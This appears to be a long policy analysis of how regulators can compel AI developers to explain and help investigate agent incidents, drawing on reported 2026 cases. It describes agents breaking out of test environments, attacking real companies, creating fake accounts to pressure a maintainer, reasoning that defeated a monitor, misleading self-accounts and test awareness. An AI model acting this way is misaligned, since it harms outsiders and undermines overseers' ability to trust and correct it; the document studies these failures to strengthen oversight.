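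This duty begins with an inspection, which can be a routine check or follow a complaint or an incident. Officials can then ask how a chatbot works, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't mention transcripts, root causes or replays. "Necessary" assistance could include searching logs or setting up a test, and the authority would presumably decide what is necessary. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend its service.

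The duty falls on whoever offers the service, including through an API. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model is therefore a provider, and it may have to explain training data it has never seen. The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. The Library of Congress' *China* points out that they exclude developing and using generative AI that is not offered to the public, so Article 19 would not cover an agent that escaped from a purely internal test.

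The duty to assist is older than the duty to explain. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, already required providers to keep network logs, cooperate with security assessments and inspections, and give necessary technical and data support. The January 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) repeated the duty to assist and extended it to companies that supply the technology to a service. The 2023 measures added the list of things a provider must explain but did not expressly extend the duty to suppliers. The deep synthesis rules are therefore a better model for a drafter who wants to cover the developer behind a service.

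Newer Chinese rules come closer to a duty to explain incidents. Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require network operators to analyse the cause of a significant incident and report their findings within 30 days of dealing with it. But if an AI agent broke into a delivery company's server, that duty would most naturally fall on the delivery company. The agent's developer, which has the transcripts, might have no duty under the rule. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but add no specific duty to explain an incident.

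### American subpoenas

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack. Around 1 October, his office served the company with an investigative subpoena for more detail about its models' security and risks, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The day before, OpenAI said it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. In some cases, the models had bypassed security controls or might have disrupted an online service.

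The attorney general could issue this subpoena even though a state official had put the attack below SB 53's reporting threshold, because California's Government Code gives heads of state departments a general power to issue subpoenas and written questions in matters within their authority. Bonta said that developers must prevent cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service", so his office doesn't accept that testing is exempt. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI broke any law.

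The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has also used general powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

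The FTC would rely on its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer told customers that it securely isolated its tests, and internal messages showed that staff knew otherwise, the statement might be deceptive. An attack on another company's server is harder to bring under this power, because the victim is not a consumer of the developer's product. A developer could raise this objection, but American courts usually enforce an agency's demand if the material is reasonably relevant to a lawful inquiry. The agency doesn't have to prove a violation first.

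In consumer protection cases, the FTC usually issues a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. It can require documents, oral testimony and "written reports or answers to questions", so the agency can obtain explanations as well as existing files. Testimony is especially useful when a written answer is vague, because an official can ask an executive about who approved the restart of a test and what that person knew. However, these powers do not clearly require a developer to run a replay or give officials a working copy of the model.

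General powers also leave more for the investigator to decide. The developer has no standing list of what to preserve, and two agencies may ask for overlapping material in different formats. But a court can enforce a subpoena, unlike the White House's October demand for immediate disclosure.

### How far each power reaches

| Power | When officials can use it | How specific it is | Explanation | Tests and technical help |
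|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 | To assess a model developer's compliance | Broad, but each request must specify the information | Probably, through written answers | No express duty |
| AI Act, Article 92 | When Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Very specific under the 2026 rules | No express duty | Access to the model, including its weights |
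| AI Act, Article 74(12) and (13) | When an authority needs the material to supervise a high-risk system | Specific, with strict conditions for source code | No express duty | Access to data and, as a last resort, code |
| AI Act, Article 75a | To supervise certain AI systems, mainly those from the model's own developer | Moderately specific | Yes | Access to the system |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 69 and 72 | To supervise very large platforms and search engines | Moderately specific | Yes | Access to databases and algorithms |
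| China, Article 19 | During an inspection of a public service | Specific on explanations, vague on help | Yes | Yes, where "necessary" |
| California subpoena | During an investigation by the attorney general | Depends on the subpoena | Through written questions or testimony | No express duty |
| FTC demands | During an investigation of unfair or deceptive practices | Depends on the demand | Through written answers or testimony | No express duty |

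In the invented case, the AI Office could use Article 91 to obtain the transcripts, the gateway logs and a written account of why the agent broke in. If the account was unconvincing, it could use Article 92 to run the model itself. The AI Office would probably struggle if only the developer's internal tools could read the transcripts, or if nobody outside the company could rebuild the test. Article 92's ban on technical constraints would help it get access to the model, but Article 91 has no similar rule for confusing records.

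A new law could combine the better parts of these powers. It could let officials act on a reasonable suspicion that an agent exceeded its limits, even if the event was not reportable or the developer had not released the model. It could take the list of what officials can access from the EU's implementing regulation and the duty to explain from Article 75a. China's duty to assist is a reasonable starting point for technical help, but a law with large fines should define that help and specify who decides when the developer has given enough.

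The hardest choice is whether to make developers produce evidence that doesn't yet exist. A limited duty to replay the developer's own incident seems justified, because the developer already has the model and the test, and a few hundred runs would usually cost far less than training a model. Retraining a large model to check one theory could cost millions of dollars and still leave the cause uncertain, so officials should have to show why cheaper tests would not do before requiring it.

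## Explaining why the system did what it did

When officials who already have the transcripts and logs ask why an agent attacked a company, several answers can be correct. The agent may have had a route to the internet, its task may have had no permitted solution, its training may have rewarded persistence, or something in the model's internal computation may have favoured continuing. These are four levels of explanation, and a regulator needs each for a different decision.

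| Level | Question it answers for a regulator | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Whom did the agent affect, and was the incident reportable? | Reconstruction from transcripts and logs |
| Settings and safeguards | What must the developer fix before it resumes, and had it taken adequate precautions? | Inspection of the set-up; replay with one condition changed |
| Training | Will other copies and later models do the same, and does this model need retraining? | Comparison of model versions; tracing to training data |
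| Computation inside the model | Did the written reasoning reflect what drove the behaviour, and can monitors rely on it? | Interpretability (reading a model's internal states) |

Explaining an incident at one level doesn't explain it at the others. A gap in a network gateway explains how an agent could leave its test environment but not why it tried to, so a developer that only closes the gap still has a model that may use the next one. A victim also needs to know which of its servers the agent reached, which a finding about training doesn't show.

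The evidence also gets weaker further down the table. In 2026 a developer with complete records can usually establish the sequence of events and often show which settings mattered. It can sometimes show that training contributed, but can rarely say anything firm about the computation.

### Two incidents under investigation

In July 2026, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute was giving models hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual product safeguards. It ran the challenge 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 such actions, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with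 the test, to accept the code. AISI found no real-world harm. In October it published a study of the causes, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given.

In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four break-ins by its own models. It studied three of the break-ins in depth. The models were doing similar hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

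### Reconstructing the events

Investigators first put the agent's actions in order and check each one against outside evidence, such as the victim's logs. They then mark the first step outside the task, the first sign that an outsider was involved, and the first harm. It helps to list what the agent did and what it wrote in separate columns, because the two can differ.

Even a bare chronology can be useful. In Anthropic's Mythos 5 run, the agent reached the internet at action 30, settled on its harmful plan by about action 70 and published the package at about action 1,400. A working monitor would have had more than 1,300 actions in which to stop it, so a regulator could reasonably ask why no monitor did.

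During a long run, an agent's history can become too long for the model to process. The software then replaces the history with a summary that the model writes, and the agent works from that summary. In the UK incident, Mythos 5's summary described real people as "personas". A mistake like this can pass from one summary to the next, so investigators need every summary as well as the full history behind it.

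When the records are complete, this method establishes what happened more reliably than any other method establishes why it happened. Its main weakness is that large numbers of outputs are hard to review by hand. Both investigations used AI models to classify them, and Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't check all the classifications by hand.

### Finding the settings that mattered

The next step is to list every control that should have stopped the agent and record whether it was missing, switched off or ineffective. The lists for these two incidents would differ, because only the UK institute had given its models internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out.

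Some of the institute's exercises also had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of 10 runs with these instructions. Cyber Daily reports that the institute thought the apparently unsolvable tasks had pushed models towards more transgressive solutions. The testers had also assumed they didn't need to tell a model with alignment training not to deceive people.

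Each of these faults is a plausible cause, but a list of faults can't show which ones made a difference. A replay can, if the investigators do it in this order:

1. Choose a point in the transcript shortly before the harmful action.
2. Restore the exact model version, its instructions and its history up to that point.
3. Replace every live connection with simulated replies, so that the replay can't hurt anyone.
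4. Run the model many times without changes, to learn how often it repeats the action.
5. Change one condition and run it the same number of times.
6. Classify both sets of runs by a rule fixed in advance, and compare them.

By replaying two attacks that look alike from outside, Anthropic found that they had different causes. In the unchanged replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero. So Opus 4.7 responded to being told that it lacked permission, but not to further evidence that the company was real, which it had already recognised.

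Mythos 5 was harder to stop. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, evidence that the internet was real raised how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test about 45% of the time. A line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one.

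Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An instruction given at the start of a run lasting 10 hours or more may therefore be a weak safeguard. A developer whose main fix is better instructions should have to test them late in a long run.

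Replays can also show that an apparent safeguard is unreliable. The research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking it, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### The UK institute's replays

In August the institute was unsure when the agent had realized it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Mythos 5 had called its targets personas, so the obvious hypothesis was that it attacked them because it thought they were simulated characters.

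Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by editing the model's summary of its own work. They first replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. With each version, they either let the model resume its task for up to 50 turns with simulated replies, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. They ran 225 samples for each of ten models, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

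After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation, because correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but not its behaviour. An explicit prohibition changed the behaviour much more. However, the corrections appeared in a summary, which a model may give less weight than its operator's instructions. The replays also began after Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer, so they tested whether it would stop rather than whether it would have started.

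The problem appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, which often attacked in conditions where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. But the result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in three models.

### How many replays are enough?

In the hypothetical case of the delivery company, the developer partly blamed a test that rewarded copied answers. Suppose the developer replays the incident 100 times with the reward, and the agent attacks in 30 runs. Without the reward, the agent attacks in 24 of 100 runs. The developer would like to report that removing the reward cut attacks by a fifth.

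The data don't support that, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of this size. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary if the developer repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The 95% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 6 points plus or minus about 12, so it runs from about 6 points worse to 18 points better. The replay therefore hasn't shown that removing the reward had any effect. But the result is still compatible with a reduction of 18 points, which would be important, so we can't conclude that the reward was harmless.

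If the developer ran 1,000 replays of each kind and got the same percentages, the interval would be an improvement of about 2 to 10 points, which would be reasonable evidence of a modest effect. The developer would need about 850 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 6 points. Much smaller samples are enough to detect large effects. The UK institute needed only 25 runs of each kind to show that its explicit prohibition worked, because attacks fell from 25 to 3.

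A developer that tests 20 irrelevant changes at this level of confidence has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to have an effect. Officials who see only the replay with that change can't tell that it was one of 20, so the developer should report every change it tried.

### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

The easiest way to find out why a model did something is to read its written reasoning or ask it. Both have some value, and Järviniemi and colleagues consider the written reasoning crucial to understanding their incident at all. But a model's account of itself is another output of the system under investigation, and it can be wrong without any sign of error.

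On 30 July, Anthropic publicly attributed the break-ins mainly to operational failures. It also suggested that its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's statements about them.

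In an experiment, separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could read the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so in the middle of the task.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary follow-up questions and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as private. In 56% of the cases where it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it then said there was no risk. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

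Opus 4.7's answers show that a model's confession may be no more reliable than its denial. The model first claimed to be authorised in 75% of answers. When Anthropic asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model said every time that it was not authorised. It may have reconsidered, or it may have been agreeing with a leading question. An investigator who wants a particular explanation can probably get a model to give it.

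Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. All of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers think Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. This explanation fits the evidence well, but it is an inference, because nobody observed the process directly.

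Misleading reasoning can also defeat monitoring. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the written reasoning was left out. A developer should therefore give officials the actions and tool results in a form they can read separately from the model's commentary.

### When the model suspects a test

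In replays and simulated tests, unlike in ordinary engineering experiments, the system may recognise the experiment and behave differently, which can distort the results. A model may attack more often if it infers that its targets are fake, because attacking them would harm nobody. It may also behave better than it would in real use if it infers that someone is testing its alignment.

The UK institute left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results for the first reason. In 89% of runs in a separate set of simulated scenarios, Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, so its attacks in those scenarios are hard to interpret. Anthropic had the same problem with its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, where the model treated the situation as fake in some way in every run with a severely harmful action. The original incident was serious because the model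 was wrong to conclude that the situation was fake, and a simulation can't reproduce that mistake.

Discarding all such results would be a mistake, because models sometimes also say that they are in a simulation during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for internal use, and the July incidents show what can follow. The institute recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

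Comparing two sets of replays reduces the problem, because suspicion that is equally common in both sets will partly cancel out. But the change made between the sets may itself make the model suspicious. If a developer adds a sentence insisting that a stranger is real, the scene may look more staged, and attacks might then fall because the model suspects a test and is being cautious. The developer should therefore report how often the model mentions a test in each set alongside the attack rates, although this count misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down.

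### Tracing the behaviour to training

Testing different versions of a model in the same situation can show whether a later version behaves better. It can't by itself show why, because developers change many things between versions, including the training data, the rewards and the size of the model.

Both organisations compared Mythos 5 with newer Anthropic models. The institute used 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic used two simulated tests of its own.

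| Share of runs in which the model... | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (UK institute) | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Tried to escape its test environment (Anthropic) | 59% | 15% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in all three tests, but the absolute rates are much less consistent. For Opus 5, they are 1% in one hacking test and 31% in the other. Anthropic counted more kinds of action as severe, and its simulator tried to provoke bad behaviour. A regulator can use such figures to compare models within one test, but shouldn't quote them as the rate to expect in ordinary use.

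The two organisations disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic at least partly credits improvements in training. The institute is not convinced, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs.

A developer can get closer to a cause by searching its training records for earlier instances of the behaviour and checking whether they became more common during training. If training rewarded the behaviour, the rate should usually rise. Anthropic searched for episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model recognised a rule and argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late in training. About 0.025% of its training episodes included reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused because the setting was simulated.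 These came mostly from a group of computer tasks, some of which were unsolvable because of design flaws.

A falling rate is evidence against the idea that training steadily rewarded bad reasoning. Training could still be a cause, since a habit can come from an earlier stage or appear more strongly in a new situation. Many training tasks were simulations, so Mythos 5 may have learned to assume it was in one whenever it was unsure. Anthropic raises this possibility but hasn't demonstrated it.

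Retraining is the strongest test. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of alignment exercises, including tasks where the right response was to accept failure. It then scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 in 12 simulated scenarios. The average was about 5.2 for the midway copy, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the copy trained on the broader set.

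This is better evidence than a comparison of released models because both copies had the same starting point. It also bears on Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5, one trained with some early alignment exercises and one without. Anthropic chose the version without them, which staff found more usable, and now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably made the model less aligned.

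Anthropic still reports no single root cause and can't fully explain why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5. The experiment shows that more alignment training reduces biased reasoning in simulated tests, but it doesn't show that the lack of this training caused the attack. The extra training might also make a model better at recognising such tests. An outside investigator can't reach even this partial explanation without the training records. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason towards finishing the task, but they call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about the training.

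### Reading the model's internal states

A language model computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. In an incident investigation, they would choose a moment in the transcript, record the activations, interpret them with one or more tools and compare the result with what the model wrote. They would then repeat this at moments where they don't expect the same signal, to check whether the tool finds it everywhere.

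Anthropic used two tools on the Mythos 5 transcript. The first turns activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's paragraphs contained a signal that the surroundings were real, although the nearby text expressed no doubt. The second tool measures how closely activations resemble those that usually come before a given word. Where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, signals for words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text.

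These results fit the idea that the model had doubts it didn't express, but Anthropic calls them inconclusive on their own. The first tool can produce false output, and the second found only a small gap. Some apparent signs of rationalisation may also just describe the text, as when a tool reports "building a justification" while the model is writing an argument for continuing.

Anthropic's readings show which internal signals accompanied the behaviour, but they don't establish that those signals caused it. To test that, researchers would have to change the suspected signal and run the model enough times to detect whether the attacks became rarer. Without such an experiment, a regulator applying the American states' deception test shouldn't treat a reading of activations as proof that a model knowingly misled its developer, though it could reasonably treat a mismatch as a reason to examine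 the transcript more closely.

### Can the law demand an explanation the developer lacks?

Several laws let regulators ask a developer what caused an incident. The dispute is over whether the developer breaks the law by truthfully answering that it doesn't know.

The case for a strict duty starts from the fact that only the developer has the control needed to investigate properly, so if ignorance were an excuse, the developer would benefit from not looking. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it analysed these incidents, and it built a test for such reasoning afterwards. The EU's Code of Practice already calls for a root cause analysis. A supporter of strict duties could add that a company that can't explain a dangerous model shouldn't run it without very strong containment.

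However, developers can't report a cause that nobody knows, whatever the penalty. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own model and records, found no definitive cause. If the law punishes developers for failing to give a cause, they will give one, probably a plausible story taken from the model's own reasoning. Anthropic's explanation in July was of that kind, although nobody had threatened it with a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act also lets the Commission fine a developer for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A developer strictly required to state a cause could therefore be fined for guessing wrong, or for admitting that it doesn't know, since that answer could be treated as incomplete.

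Current laws are better read as not requiring the impossible. A developer is not withholding information under Article 91 if it fails to report a cause that nobody has found. It can also meet the EU and Chinese duties to explain by describing how its system works and what it knows about the failure, even if it doesn't know why a particular agent misbehaved.

A new law could avoid much of the dispute by treating the levels differently. It could fairly require a definite account of the events and settings, because the developer controls the records and the test environment and is at fault if it fails to keep them. For training and internal computation, the law can require a competent investigation but not a particular result.

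### A duty to report findings and their limits

The alternative is a duty to state what the developer knows, how it knows, how confident it is and what it tried. In the invented case, the developer's explanation might look like this:

| What the developer knows | How it knows | Confidence | What it tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied files from three companies | Transcripts match the companies' logs | High | Searched every run of the same test; found no other victims |
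| A gap in the gateway let the agent out | Engineers reproduced the exit, then closed it | High | Tested every other known route |
| The reward for copied answers has no demonstrated effect | 30 attacks in 100 replays with it, 24 in 100 without | Low either way | One change so far; 1,000 replays of each kind to follow |
| This model attacks more often than the previous version | 30 attacks in 100 replays, against 5 in 100 | High for the difference; cause unknown | Searched training records; did not retrain |
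| Nothing reliable about internal computation | No usable evidence | None | Read activations at four moments; results conflicted |

Such a duty would have improved Anthropic's first explanation. In July the company could have reported with high confidence that its models repeatedly called their surroundings simulated. It would have had to report low confidence that this belief caused the attacks, because it had not yet done the replays that later undermined that claim. A regulator would then have known not to rely on the claim. Anthropic came close to meeting the duty voluntarily 41 days later, in its September assessment, which sets out the limits of each method, separates weak results from strong ones and states that the root cause is unknown. So the duty is practical for a large developer, at least if it has about six weeks.

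A duty to report what was tried and how confident the developer is in each cause would work less well against a developer that doesn't want to find the cause. Such a developer could truthfully answer, "We tried nothing and have no confidence in any cause." The law therefore needs to set a minimum investigation for serious cases. A reasonable minimum would be a full reconstruction of the incident, replays of the main suspected causes with the number of runs fixed beforehand, a comparison with at least one other model version, and a search of the training records. Interpretability is too unreliable in 2026 to be required, and retraining is too expensive to require every time.

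A developer could also report only flattering experiments or describe weak evidence as strong. If it had to list every replay it ran, including those that found nothing, leaving some out would be a false statement rather than a matter of emphasis. Confidence levels such as "high" also need definitions. For a claim about cause, "high" might mean that a replay or retraining experiment produced a clear difference and that no other test contradicted it. By that standard, neither organisation could report high confidence in a training cause for Mythos 5's attacks.

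Some developers would have an incentive to call everything uncertain so that nobody could hold them responsible. The law can deal with this by requiring safety measures even when the cause is unknown. A developer that can't explain why its agent attacked a stranger can't promise that the agent won't do it again, so it should have to keep the model under stricter containment until replays show that its repair works. There should be enough replays to detect a failure.

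## Giving regulators technical help

A regulator can have every transcript from an incident and still be unable to use them. There may be too many to read, the agents may have written in their own shorthand, or the files may open only in the developer's software. Some questions can be answered only by running the model. Few laws clearly require developers to help with any of this, so the best examples so far come from investigations that developers invited.

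### What the help consists of

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best documented. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They received five kinds of help:

- **Tools to search and decode logs.** The agents' main message board held about 1.2 million relevant entries, most of them fragments of files that the agents had split up to send. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to sort these into roughly 6,000 files and 63,000 messages.
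- **Staff who answer questions.** They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the datasets together.
- **Work done to order.** They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for more data and OpenAI staff retrieved it. One OpenAI researcher also helped them check that the board's other 18.8 million entries didn't look like messages.
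- **Access to a model.** OpenAI let them use Sol without the safeguards that had at first blocked their cybersecurity questions.
- **Computing power.** They used about $400,000 of free credits. OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute (a token is a short piece of text).

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers asked staff how these were chosen, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board, and the researchers substantially revised their report. A regulator should ask how the developer chose a dataset before spending weeks on it. The developer also has to let its staff answer. Anthropic's agreement with METR on Anthropic's own break-ins permits employees to share confidential information for an initial eight weeks.

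OpenAI withheld important help by not letting the researchers query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. It had deactivated and encrypted the model, so although the researchers could read what those agents wrote, they couldn't replay the incident. OpenAI was right to secure a model that had just attacked a company, but it could have run the model offline for the researchers in a supervised session.

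Using Sol to read the transcripts was also awkward, since Sol had run the other 5% or so of the agents. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers found no case of Sol lying but weren't confident they would have noticed. A regulator could reduce this risk by having a second, unrelated model read the same transcripts. An openly available model can run on a machine inside the developer's building, so no transcript has to leave.

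### Levels of access to the model

Much of the debate about access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights and activations, and allows fine-tuning (training the model a little further). The paper also coined the term "outside-the-box" access for access to surrounding material, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results.

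Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone can expose a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. It also reveals little about causes. For an incident, the levels compare roughly as follows.

| What officials can do | Incident question it can help settle | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Does it still misbehave in this situation, and how often? | Low: an account and some hundreds of runs | The model may recognise the test |
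| Query it and see its written reasoning | Did it notice the outsider, or suspect a test? | Low to provide, but much more to read | The reasoning may mislead, and rivals could learn from a leak |
| Adjust it by fine-tuning | Can a little training bring back a behaviour that the developer removed? | Moderate: computing time and an engineer who knows the settings | It may create a more dangerous copy, which someone must delete |
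| Inspect its weights and activations | Did some internal signal drive the behaviour? | High: scarce specialists, for weeks | Theft of the weights; inconclusive results |
| Read training records and code | Did training reward the behaviour? | High: staff must find and explain the records | Exposure of trade secrets |

Later work disputes how much access is needed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and says it carries fewer risks than stronger forms. It also calls the results of querying "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. That is fair for simpler systems, but not for models that change their behaviour when a query looks like a test.

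*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats a model's written reasoning as an optional part of black-box access, and notes that it can show whether the model was unable to do a task or refused. It counts fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box or near-white-box access. A law that promised officials "grey-box access" would therefore leave room for dispute over whether they may fine-tune the model, so it's safer for the law to list the permitted operations.

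According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluations are still black-box. The investigations of 2026 suggest that officials need more access than that, though full access to the weights may not be the most useful addition. Järviniemi and colleagues got their main results from replays with written reasoning visible and the cyber safeguards off, but they lacked information about training. Anthropic's inspection of activations was inconclusive. A regulator should normally ask for written reasoning and training records first, and for the weights when it has a particular theory to test.

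When officials need the weights, they can study them without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run any analysis but can't download the model. In another version, auditors write and debug their analysis on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. Some combinations of outputs would still let an outsider reconstruct parts of the weights, so someone has to rule on the developer's objections to particular requests. The third option is for auditors to work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency also works on site, with more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities.

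### Material that officials cannot read

One message from the OpenAI agents' board reads "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A programmer could decipher some of it, but an official would need an annotated version, such as one based on METR's explanations.

| Part of the message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zz | A prefix that put the message first, because the agents' tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order |
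| HELP | A request to other agents |
| PHASEONE | A short name taken from the program that the agent had to attack |
| ARV010841 | The bug that the agent had to use |
| NO_CONSUMER | Nothing else in the program uses the bug's output, so the bug can't reveal the secret |
| SEEK_IDEA | The agent wants suggestions |

In other words, the agent had an impossible task and was asking around. METR misread some of this vocabulary too. It thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a joint project until its third visit, when it learned that the word referred to an agent. A plain-language glossary helps prevent such errors if it gives each term's meaning, an example, and how sure the developer is of the meaning. Officials should choose which passages the developer annotates, including some at random, because the developer might choose only harmless ones.

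Biological and chemical material needs different handling. If officials want to know whether a model gave someone real help with a pathogen, a specialist whom the government has vetted to see sensitive information can read the model's answer in a secure room with no outside network and no copying. Officials should not circulate the answer themselves. The expert then answers fixed questions about whether the information was correct, whether it went beyond what a search engine offers, and whether a novice could have acted on it. The officials receive the ratings and a general description, but not the instructions the model gave. Two experts should rate the material separately, since nobody else in the case can check their judgement.

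These experts are scarce, and some already work with developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among the company's evaluators. An expert who has assessed a model for its developer shouldn't be the only expert advising the regulator after that model causes an incident.

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes two arrangements for examining sensitive material such as code and trade secrets. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing the material, and a clean team is a group that may see confidential information but takes no part in competitive decisions. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used something similar when they investigated the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation saw the full transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted ones, so most staff could contribute without seeing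 the sensitive parts.

If only the developer's software can read a file, the developer should deliver a converted copy, the original, the software that reads it, and a short sample decoded by hand. Officials can then run the sample themselves to check whether the conversion loses anything.

### How US crash investigators use manufacturers' engineers

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, has faced the same difficulty for decades with aircraft and, more recently, with cars. It investigates accidents but doesn't regulate or fine anyone. Under its party system, it invites organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, to join an investigation. Their engineers work in groups led by an NTSB investigator and help to gather and interpret the facts, but the agency alone determines the probable cause. Parties can't send lawyers to represent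 them, and they sign an agreement that restricts what they may publish.

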